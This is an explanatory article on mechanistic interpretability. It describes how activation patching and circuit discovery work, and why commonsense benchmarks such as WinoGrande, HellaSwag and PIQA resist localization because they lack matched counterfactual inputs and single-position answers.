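# Why commonsense reasoning benchmarks resist localization of model components

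## What a circuit experiment needs and what commonsense benchmarks supply

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of the work on language models is localization, which means finding the parts of a model that causally produce a given behaviour. Researchers developed commonsense reasoning benchmarks separately, to test whether software could use the background knowledge that human readers take for granted. These benchmarks are collections of short questions about everyday situations that most people find trivial. Three of the best known are the Winograd Schema Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA.

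Researchers have localized a fair number of behaviours using sentences they generated from templates, but very few using established benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares localization methods on grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark, and describes this as among the first interpretability studies of a realistic benchmark task. Benchmarks are rarely used partly because localization experiments need questions in a particular form, which most commonsense questions don't have.

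### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next. Between input and output, each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it.

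Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions by bringing over a weighted mixture of the information at the tokens so far. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small feed-forward network that transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the usual subject of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can overwrite the output of one head, leave the other 143 in place, and see how the prediction changes.

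A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, say a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model. By their criteria, the model should fail at the task without the circuit, and the circuit should still do the task after the experimenter ablates every other component by replacing its output with something uninformative.

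### Indirect object identification, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". A simple procedure solves this task, called indirect object identification (IOI): find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and write the one that is left.

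To find the components that carry out this procedure, the experimenter needs a second prompt. The sentence above is the base input. A good counterfactual input, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use for this task, changes only the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Now the right continuation is "John". Activation patching compares the two prompts in three runs:

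1. Run the model on the base input and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and record the prediction, which should favour "John".
3. Run it on the counterfactual input again, but overwrite one component's output with the value stored in the first run, and let all later layers recompute.

If the model's prediction in the third run shifts back towards "Mary", the overwritten component carried information about which name occurred twice. The experimenter repeats the third run for every head and every MLP layer to map their effects. The method's strength is that it filters out components that respond to what the two prompts share. Components that handle English word order, or the fact that a person's name should come next, produce nearly the same output in both runs, so swapping their outputs changes almost nothing.

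Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the counterfactual run into the base run. This tests which components the model needs for the right answer, whereas restoring the answer in the counterfactual run tests which components are sufficient for it. If two heads do the same job, either one may restore the answer by itself, but losing just one does no damage.

Researchers usually measure the swing with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability for the right name was 49%, because other continuations took up the rest. The logit difference ignores those continuations. If a component makes names in general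 more likely, it raises both logits and its effect cancels out. Zhang and Nanda also recommend the logit difference because raw probability can overlook components that push against the right answer.

They also rescale it, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the base behaviour in full:

patching effect = (LD(patched) − LD(counterfactual)) / (LD(base) − LD(counterfactual))

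In a hypothetical example, the logit difference is 3.5 on the base input and −3.5 on the counterfactual input, and patching one head raises the counterfactual difference to −1.4. The effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. However, a patch that destroyed the model's preference and left both names with equal logits would score 0.5 without carrying any information about Mary.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a narrower variant that changes only the direct route from one component to another. Their counterfactual inputs contained three unrelated names in place of the original two. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others pass this information on and turn attention away from the repeated name. The name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

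How much of the behaviour such a circuit accounts for is its faithfulness. In the form that Mueller and colleagues adopt, it reads

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the score, usually the average logit difference over many prompts, and m(N) is the score of the full network N. C is the circuit, and m(C) is the score when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. ∅ is the empty circuit, so m(∅) is the score when every component is ablated. Subtracting m(∅) removes any preference that exists without the circuit. At f = 0 the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit, and at f = 1 it matches the full model. f can exceed 1 if the components left out were working against the right answer.

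The IOI circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. That percentage leaves out the baseline, which amounts to setting m(∅), the empty circuit's score, to zero. If the empty circuit had scored 1.0, the IOI circuit's faithfulness would have been 2.10 / 2.56, or about 82%.

Even a task this clean does not guarantee a complete circuit, and is closer to a minimum condition for finding any circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 87% of the original score. When Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the circuit using plain activation patching, with the logit difference as the metric, they detected one of the three name mover heads.

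### What the experiment takes for granted

IOI sentences suit this procedure so well that it is easy to overlook how much they contribute. Five properties do most of the work.

The two inputs differ in one controlled respect. Patching can only pick out components whose output changes between the runs, so the change in the prompt determines what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the counterfactual prompt contains a random name, for example, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random one. If two prompts differ in topic, wording and answer at once, patching changes all three and the resulting map combines their effects. Random noise or zeros can replace the second prompt, but this has its own problems.

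Token positions line up across the two prompts. In the example, the tenth token of both prompts (counting the comma) is the name in the second clause, so a stored activation is patched into the same position it came from. If a name took three tokens in only one prompt, every later word would shift, and the patch would overwrite one word's activation with another's. Mueller and colleagues therefore checked that every name in their IOI set is a single token in every model they tested. For their ablations, Wang and colleagues averaged activations only across sentences from the same template, because the grammatical role of a position varies between templates.

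The answers in a circuit experiment are short and compete for the same token position. "Mary" and "John" are both candidates for the next token, so a single run gives both logits. Hanna and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are" and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". Twenty-token answers can't be compared this way because each one spans twenty positions.

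A circuit experiment needs many items that call for the same procedure. Results on one prompt may reflect that prompt's quirks, so experimenters average over many. Zhang and Nanda used 500 IOI prompts, and Wang and colleagues used sentences from 15 templates. The average is informative only if the same heads perform the same functions throughout. If a head restores 40% of the logit difference on a tenth of the items and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 4%, which will probably be indistinguishable from noise. Even in IOI, a small change to the prompts can make the procedure fail. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice and dropping the repeated name no longer identified the answer. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% before.

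Finally, the model answers correctly on both inputs. If it wrote "Mary" after both prompts, there would be no change in the answer to trace, and the denominator of the patching effect would shrink towards zero. Mueller and colleagues state this requirement as a general condition for a meaningful analysis. Whether a model meets it depends partly on the scoring. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but scored 92% in Mueller and colleagues' test, where it had to produce the answer freely. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used IOI partly for its single-token answers and controlled templates, measured 79.7% on its own prompts.

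### The make-up of the benchmarks

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such pairs at the start of the 2010s as an alternative to the Turing test and named them after Terry Winograd, who gave an example in 1972. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out further conditions. Both sentences must read naturally, and the answer must not be obvious from basic facts about word meaning or from simple word association. A pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic fails because pills cannot be pregnant. A pair about a racecar and a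 school bus going fast or slow also fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

Experts wrote the schemas by hand. Ernest Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour. The collection (WSC) holds 150 schemas. A standard file drawn from it contains 285 single sentences, and many papers report results on only the first 273.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) attempted this at scale in *WinoGrande*. They paid crowd workers to write twin sentences of 15 to 30 words with at least 70% of their words in common, and replaced the pronoun with a blank to fill from two options. In one pair, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, and the person in the blank has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other. The workers produced 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers. An algorithm then discarded questions whose answer a simple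 classifier could predict from a language model's internal representation of the text. The full release has 43,972 questions and the filtered core 12,282. Because the algorithm filtered sentences individually, it could delete one twin and keep the other, so about a third of the core questions have no partner.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the real continuation of a short text from four endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took 25,000 contexts from captions of ActivityNet videos and 45,000 from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. A language model generated the three wrong endings for each context, and the researchers selected them to fool another model but seem absurd to people. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces an item in which a man on a water ski floats in the water behind a tow rope. Two of the endings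 are "goes over several speeds, trying to stay upright" and "is seated in a boat with three other people", which cannot be aligned word for word. Generated endings average 13 tokens for the video captions and 41 for WikiHow.

PIQA (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers physical know-how. Crowd workers saw a craft or repair project from instructables.com for inspiration, then wrote a goal, a solution, and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. For making an outdoor pillow, the solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the trick replaces the bag with a tin can. Another pair differs in whether the taco filling goes "into" or "onto" the hard shell. The dataset has over 16,000 training items, with about 2,000 more for development and 3,000 for testing. Solutions average 21.3 words, and in roughly 60% of items the two solutions are only one or two word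 edits apart. In other items, the two solutions have almost nothing in common. For setting the clocks in a house, one solution is to buy digital clocks, and the other is to have someone call out the time from a solar clock to a helper indoors.

### Where the questions and the method part ways

PIQA's close pairs differ only in the answers. The trash bag and the tin can are both answers to one question, and only the trash bag is right. Patching also requires a second question to which the tin can is the right answer, and PIQA has none. HellaSwag likewise has no counterparts to its contexts. Winograd schemas do come as pairs of inputs with opposite answers, so they are the natural choice for a circuit study of a commonsense benchmark.

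| Requirement | Winograd schemas (WSC, WinoGrande) | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs differ in one controlled respect | Yes, in one or two words for WSC; about a third of WinoGrande's core questions lack a twin | No, each context stands alone | No, the small edits are between answers to the same goal |
| Token positions line up | Often, if the swapped words have equally many tokens | No second input to line up | No second input to line up |
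| Short answers compared at one position | Short noun phrases, but the deciding word usually comes after the pronoun or blank | No, endings run to 13 or 41 tokens on average | Rarely; close pairs allow a comparison at the first differing word |
| Many items solved by the same procedure | Same sentence form, different knowledge from schema to schema | No, the topics range over all the videos and how-to articles | No, each item turns on its own objects and properties |
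| Model right on both inputs | Can be checked pair by pair | Cannot be checked without a second input | Cannot be checked without a second input |

Winograd schemas suit a circuit experiment less well than the table suggests. GPT-style models read from left to right, so at the word "it" in the trophy sentence, the model has not yet seen "large" or "small" and cannot have determined what the pronoun refers to. The experimenter has to add text after the sentence, such as the question "What is too large?", and read the answer from that point, or compare the probabilities of two full sentences in which each candidate noun replaces the pronoun. Either method adds something that the original schema did not contain.

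Items with the same form also require different kinds of knowledge. Kocijan and colleagues give examples in which the reader has to know that a sack on top of another must come off first, that a pillar blocks the view of a stage, or that a person whose generosity a friend ignores will feel hurt. The rule about repeated names solves every IOI sentence. Nobody has written down a comparable rule that covers both the sack and the pillar, and whether a model uses a shared mechanism for them would have to be tested, not assumed.

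Models can still answer most of the questions. Systems scored above 90% on WSC in 2019. For WinoGrande, *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B (2024) and 87.5% for GPT-4 (2023), compared with 94% for people. The launch results for HellaSwag (47.3%) and PIQA (77.1%) come from fine-tuned models from 2019 and do not show how well current models perform.

Circuit work, however, needs access to a model's internals, which rules out GPT-4, and its computing demands favour small models. Mueller and colleagues used four models, the largest of them Llama-3.1 8B. Small models do considerably worse on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* reports 69.2% for Llama 2 7B and 66.6% for Pythia 12B, where guessing yields 50%. In a paired design, one wrong answer spoils the whole pair. On a test made up entirely of twins, 87.5% accuracy on single sentences guarantees that a model has both halves right in at least three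 quarters of the pairs. At 66.6% accuracy, the guarantee drops to a third.

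## Missing counterfactual inputs

Researchers can compare WinoGrande's twin sentences in a circuit experiment. PIQA and HellaSwag consist of single questions, so researchers who want to patch activations on them have to find or write a second input.

### One goal, two solutions

The outdoor pillow item from PIQA shows what is missing. Bisk and colleagues print it with one goal and two solutions:

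- Goal: Make an outdoor pillow
- Wrong solution: Blow into a tin can and tie with rubber band
- Right solution: Blow into a trash bag and tie with rubber band

The solutions are identical up to "Blow into a". An experimenter can give the model the goal and those three words, then subtract the logit of "tin" from the logit of "trash" at the next position. This prompt works as a base input if "trash" has the higher logit.

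The counterfactual input has to keep "Blow into a" and the same two candidate words, but open with a goal for which "tin" is right. PIQA's crowd workers wrote each wrong solution to fail at one particular goal, and nobody asked them for another goal it would achieve. Often there isn't one. A tin can doesn't inflate and has no loose opening to tie, so the full wrong solution is bad advice for almost any purpose. The three-word opening alone fits more goals. "Make an outdoor whistle" might lead a model to prefer "tin", but someone has to think of that goal, check the model's preference, and repeat the process for hundreds of other items.

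The two solutions can't serve as the two inputs either. If the experimenter runs the model on the goal with the trash bag solution and then on the goal with the tin can solution, the texts differ in one controlled respect, as they should. But the candidate answers are now part of the inputs, so the model has nothing left to choose. Patching would show which components respond to whether the text mentions a bag or a can. Adding "Would this work?" would make the pair usable, since the correct answer is yes for the bag and no for the can. However, the model would then judge one solution at a time instead of choosing between two, and it may be good at one task and bad at the other.

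HellaSwag has the same layout with longer answers. In the water ski item that *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* reproduces, the context stops at "he" and each of the four endings continues the sentence. A counterfactual context would also have to stop at "he", but make a different ending the natural continuation. The roughly 70,000 other contexts in the dataset can't be used for this because each has its own four endings. For example, all four water ski endings are wrong after a WikiHow passage about folding an origami owl.

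### The second input decides what patching finds

Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, so anyone who invents a second goal is also deciding what to look for. If the pillow becomes a whistle, patching would find components that carry the object's identity and those that use it to choose between a bag and a can. If "outdoor" becomes "indoor", the trash bag is still the better choice, so patching has almost no difference to measure.

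Neither change would reveal how the model recognises an instruction, or how it predicts a hollow object after "Blow into a". Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that matched pairs leave out such mechanisms by design. The usual pair of indirect object sentences also hides part of the circuit that tracks a name's position in the sentence, and he suggests that swapping the order of the names in the opening clause might expose it.

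Patching a matched pair in both directions also removes fixed preferences. In GPT-2 small, a constant bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which Nanda estimates is a third of the total logit difference. Averaging over prompts in which the two names swap roles cancels this bias. In PIQA, "trash" and "tin" never swap roles, so a component that favours "trash" after any goal would appear to respond to the pillow.

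Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, deliberately used this dependence on the second input. They gave models logic puzzles whose facts are capital letters and looked for the attention heads behind individual steps of the written reasoning. They write that patching "requires counterfactual pairs that differ precisely at the component of interest", so they generated such pairs with an algorithm. Altering a fact picks out heads that read facts and select a premise, and altering the condition of a rule picks out heads that read and match rules. In another version, the worked examples in the prompt show the rules being searched in a different order, which picks out heads that follow a search strategy. An algorithm can make these changes because the letters in such a puzzle are interchangeable. The objects in a commonsense question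 are not, since replacing "trash bag" with "tin can" also changes the physics.

Even with the same task and model, changing the counterfactual can change which attention heads appear important. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. It ranks all 144 heads by how far the logit difference falls when a head's output is replaced with its output from the counterfactual run. One counterfactual exchanges the names, so one name still occurs twice. The other uses three unrelated names, so none repeats. The published circuit has 26 heads, including four induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. None of these four ranked in the top 26 with the exchanged names, but all of them did with the three unrelated names, and one ranked second.

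### Noise, averages and unrelated questions

Experimenters can use several substitutes for a matched question. One of them, Gaussian noise, doesn't require a second text. The experimenter adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key words, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. The experimenter then runs the model on this damaged prompt and restores one component at a time from the undamaged run.

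Adding noise to "pillow" would remove the reason for preferring a bag, along with everything else the word conveys, such as that it is a noun and names a household object. Components that restore any of this information can get credit if it happens to favour "trash". The damaged prompt also has no right answer of its own, so when Zhang and Nanda measured logit differences under noise, they had to take the second answer from a matched prompt. The experimenter must also decide which words to damage. The subject is the obvious choice in "The Eiffel Tower is in", but in PIQA's question about setting all the clocks in a house accurately, the relevant information is spread over most of the sentence.

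Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with token replacement, which replaces the key words with related ones that have the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The choice made a large difference, though the models they tested were already old. For factual recall, they used 145 prompt pairs and GPT-2 XL, which answered 49% of the prompts correctly, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which agreed with an influential 2022 study that had used noise to place factual recall in the early-to-middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

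The two methods also gave different results for the indirect object circuit. With probability as the score, token replacement detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Noise detected no name mover heads and only two of those four, but it did detect one of the two main heads for spotting duplicates, which token replacement missed. Noise also made another head that responds to repeated names look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention behaviour largely disappeared on the noised prompts. They suspect, on tentative evidence, that noise puts the model into states that real text doesn't produce. They recommend token replacement, which requires the matched question that PIQA lacks.

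Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, so its effect depends on which inputs are averaged. The original indirect object study averaged over prompts with the same template, which kept the information that two people had gone somewhere and one was giving something away, and removed only who they were. An average over PIQA goals about pillows, tacos and lost property on carpets keeps little more than the general features of instructional English, so ablating a component removes whatever it contributed to the particular question, including the topic. Even with the logit difference as the score, a component that only registers "outdoor" could favour "trash" without encoding anything about what makes a good pillow. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also point out that the average can be an activation that no actual input produces.

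Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to avoid some of this damage. The method replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. A component counts as important only if no single value can replace its output across the dataset. On free-form questions, this picks out any component whose output has to vary from question to question, including those that track the grammar of the current sentence as well as those that distinguish bags from cans.

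Mueller and colleagues tested these replacements against matched counterfactual inputs. Patching every connection in a model separately takes too long, so they mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient of the score

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Nanda calculates that for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, estimating patching effects from the gradient is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position. Mueller and colleagues used the estimates to build circuits of many sizes, measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1, and averaged this distance over circuit size, so 0 is a perfect result.

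| Source of the replacement activation | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | ARC Easy, Gemma-2 2B | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched counterfactual input | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Mean over inputs | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | not run | not run | not run |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Mean ablation does far better than chance, so it is a reasonable fallback, but on most of these tasks it does much worse than a matched input. Part of the gap arises because Mueller and colleagues also used counterfactual inputs to evaluate every circuit, which they acknowledge favours circuits found in the same way. The low ARC scores also need careful interpretation, because the counterfactuals there change the order or letters of the answers without necessarily changing the scientific content.

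The remaining substitute is an ordinary question on a different topic. The pillow goal could be paired with the clock goal, each followed by "Blow into a". The clock version would show which word the model prefers when the goal doesn't point to either answer. For indirect object sentences, Nanda mentions using random tokens or arbitrary web text as the second prompt. This could reveal the components that recognise names or the task as a whole, although he warns of complications. For the pillow question, such a pair would pick out everything that distinguishes making a pillow from setting clocks. The gradient estimate would also be less reliable, because it assumes that the patch is a small change.

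Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a more general reason for caution about inputs that differ a lot. Let Y be the logit difference, a the base input, a′ the counterfactual input and M(a) the output of a component on input a. The two directions of patching measure

restoring effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

removal effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Here Y(a′, M(a)) is the score on the counterfactual input when the component's output comes from the base run. If the effects of components added up, the removal and restoring effects would be equal. Their difference, removal minus restoring, is the interaction, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. One name mover head in GPT-2 small has a restoring effect of 2.575 and a removal effect of 0.294, so its interaction is −2.281. It ranks first among all heads on one measure and twelfth on the other.

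The size of the interaction provably can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two inputs, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how sharply the score curves in between. Similar inputs keep the first two small. On a verb agreement task in which one word changes between singular and plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996, where 1 means the same order. For indirect objects, the correlation was 0.919 with exchanged names and 0.509 with three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15 with unrelated names. A question about pillows and a question about clocks have far less in common than any of these pairs, so the two directions could easily disagree even more.

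### Inputs of different lengths

The pillow goal has four words and the clock goal has thirteen, so their positions don't line up. The fourth word is "pillow" in one and "sure" in the other. Many automatic methods avoid matching positions by adding up a connection's effects over all of them, then including or excluding the connection at every position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how adding up a connection's effects across positions can distort its ranking. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another can have a total near zero, and one with a weak effect at many positions can outrank one with a strong effect at a single position. On indirect object sentences in GPT-2 small, letting opposite effects cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while different samples of the data, ranked by the same method,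 differed by only 3.9%.

Haklay and colleagues' remedy is a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every item. In a set of sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both fill the subject span, even though "Black Plague" is longer. The method scores the connections between individual tokens, adds up the scores for each pair of spans, and averages over the items. It then builds a circuit of connections between spans. To test the circuit, the experimenter translates it back into tokens for each item. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could write and apply the schemas. Once the researchers told it which tokens most affected the prediction, its schemas produced circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas.

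One of their three tasks comes from WinoBias, a 2018 benchmark for gender bias in resolving pronouns. A typical sentence is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", to which they added "The pronoun she refers to the". They used 33 pairs of templates and 32 professions. When the stereotype favored the wrong person, as in this sentence, Llama-3 8B gave the right profession 34.5% of the time and the stereotyped one 64.8%. Swapping the two professions makes the stereotype match the right answer, and the model was then correct 81.6% of the time.

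WinoBias does allow counterfactual inputs, but too many kinds of them. An experimenter could change the pronoun, exchange the professions, or do both, and Haklay and colleagues expected each choice to isolate a different part of the process. So they instead used mean ablation over 16 examples covering all the combinations. They then measured how often a circuit gave the same top token as the full model. In a model with about 34 million possible connections per prompt, circuits that distinguished positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that did not.

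This is a localized result on sentences that closely resemble Winograd schemas. However, Haklay and colleagues kept only the sentences on which the stereotype led the model to the wrong answer, because they wanted to find the components responsible for biased predictions. To resolve "she" correctly, a reader needs to know that people give away what they have too much of, and the model failed to resolve the pronoun correctly on every selected sentence. The circuit is therefore weak evidence about how a model uses that kind of knowledge when it succeeds.

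Schemas would also be hard to write for PIQA. A schema's spans must come in the same order in every item, and Haklay and colleagues had to split even the indirect object sentences into two datasets because the names came in different orders. PIQA items share little structure beyond a goal followed by a solution. A schema with just those two spans would fit every item, but it would add up all the scores within a twenty-word solution, where opposite effects could cancel again. The experimenter would also still need a second question, since a schema only lines up the items for averaging.

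### Tracing a single prompt

Some methods need no second input. One that Mueller and colleagues include, information flow routes, examines a single run and keeps a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small it scored 0.42 (lower is better), between 0.03 for attribution patching with matched inputs and 0.75 for random circuits. On ARC with Llama-3.1 8B, it did little or no better than chance, scoring 0.64 on the Easy questions and 0.76 on the Challenge questions, compared with 0.74 on both for random circuits. The evaluation used counterfactual inputs, so connections that serve both inputs equally earned no credit, and a method that sees only one run can't identify which connections those are. The method also involves no intervention, so it doesn't establish that the connections it keeps affect the answer.

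Attribution graphs are a more ambitious attempt. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. It is made of sparse features, which are units that respond to few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. For one prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then pruned the result to a graph that a person can read. In a well-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to "Austin".

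For the pillow question, a graph might show features for soft or inflatable things raising the logit of "trash". This would be useful because the experimenter wouldn't have to guess the intermediate concepts in advance. The contributions are additive, so the experimenter could also trace the difference between the logits of "trash" and "tin", which would cancel whatever raises both equally. Like PIQA, this contrasts two answers rather than two goals, so any preference for "trash" that doesn't depend on the goal would still be in the graph.

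A graph also describes the replacement more directly than it describes the model itself. Because the replacement is imperfect, the graph has to include error terms that nobody can interpret. The original method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to "pillow". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a follow-up from later in 2025, addresses this by breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a claim about a benchmark would require someone to decide when features in different graphs serve the same function.

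The researchers checked graphs by intervening on the original model. For the Dallas prompt, they used a second input, a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The Oakland prompt is easy to write because every state has a capital. A similar test of the pillow graph would need a goal for which blowing into a tin can is the right action.

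## Answer formats: full endings and answer letters

A circuit experiment needs a score as well as a second input. For indirect objects, the score can come from the logits of "Mary" and "John", but HellaSwag's answers are whole phrases. Evaluators either score the text of each ending, or list the endings under letters and score the letter the model outputs. The choice affects both how accurate a model appears and which components a patching experiment can find.

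### Scoring each ending

To score an ending as text, the evaluator appends it to the context, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the ending's tokens:

score(e) = log p(e₁ | c) + log p(e₂ | c, e₁) + … + log p(eₙ | c, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context and e₁ to eₙ are the tokens of the ending. The evaluator computes this score for every ending and counts the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers evaluated early language models this way.

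In the full-ending format, the model runs four times on each HellaSwag item, each time with only one ending. The evaluator then picks an ending by comparing the four resulting scores, so no component inside the model makes the choice.

This also leaves no shared position where patching would be informative. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations over the context are the same in all four runs, and copying them between runs changes nothing. The runs differ only within the endings, where the positions don't correspond. In the water ski item, the third word is "several" in one ending and "in" in another, so overwriting one word's activations with the other's wouldn't test anything about water skiing.

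An experimenter could instead keep two endings fixed, change the context, and measure how a patch affects the difference between their scores. This requires a counterfactual context, which HellaSwag lacks. It also spreads the patch's effect over many predictions. The score of a 41-token WikiHow ending is a sum of 41 terms, many of which mostly reflect grammar and phrasing. If a head helps at one token and hurts at another, its effects could cancel out in the total.

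Even PIQA's close pairs don't reduce to a single position. For the outdoor pillow, the difference between the two solutions is

score(trash bag) − score(tin can) = [log p("trash") − log p("tin")] + [difference over the later words]

The opening "Blow into a" cancels because the model predicts it from the same text in both runs. The closing "and tie with rubber band" is also identical in both runs, but it doesn't cancel because it follows different objects. A model that encodes the fact that bags can be tied would presumably assign "tie" a higher probability after "bag" than after "can". Part of the relevant knowledge would then affect the score after the first differing word, and an experiment that measures only the logits of "trash" and "tin" would miss it.

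Length and word frequency also affect an ending's score. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the sum. Suppose one ending has 8 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, and another has 12 tokens with a probability of 0.25 each. Their sums are −12.9 and −16.6, so the shorter ending scores higher. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −1.6 and −1.4, so the longer one scores higher. Averaging has its own bias. When the tokenizer splits a long word into pieces, the later pieces are often nearly certain, which raises the average.

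A rare word lowers an ending's score a lot under either rule. If its probability is 0.001 where a common synonym would have had 0.1, the sum falls by 4.6, nearly as much as if the ending had three extra tokens at 0.2. The evaluator can remove much of the effect of frequency by subtracting the score that each ending gets after a neutral prompt, but this requires another run per ending. Without such a correction, a component that only raises the probability of common words would appear to help whenever the right ending contains more of them.

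### Choosing a letter

The other format puts all the options into the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues give the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by the choices A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue and D. pink, and the words "The correct answer is:". The model's answer is whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the next token.

Having the model answer with a letter restores the score that circuit experiments rely on. The model scores all the candidates at one position in one run, so the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" works just as "Mary" minus "John" did. The probabilities of the words in an ending no longer enter the score directly. The format also makes it easy to build a counterfactual for any question, since moving the right option changes the right letter. Reordering shifts the positions of the options but normally keeps the prompt the same length,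 so the last tokens still line up.

However, using answer letters changes the model's task. The model can compare the endings, which it can't do when it processes them one at a time. It also has to link its chosen ending to a letter, which is called answer-symbol binding. A model may identify the correct ending and still give the wrong letter.

In an early demonstration, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right.

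| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had some of the relevant knowledge, but almost none of it affected which letter the model chose. To check this explanation, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that require no knowledge, such as which of four options corresponds to the token "concent", where one of the options is "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models put their probability on the four letters but spread it evenly, so they had learned to answer with a letter but couldn't identify the correct one.

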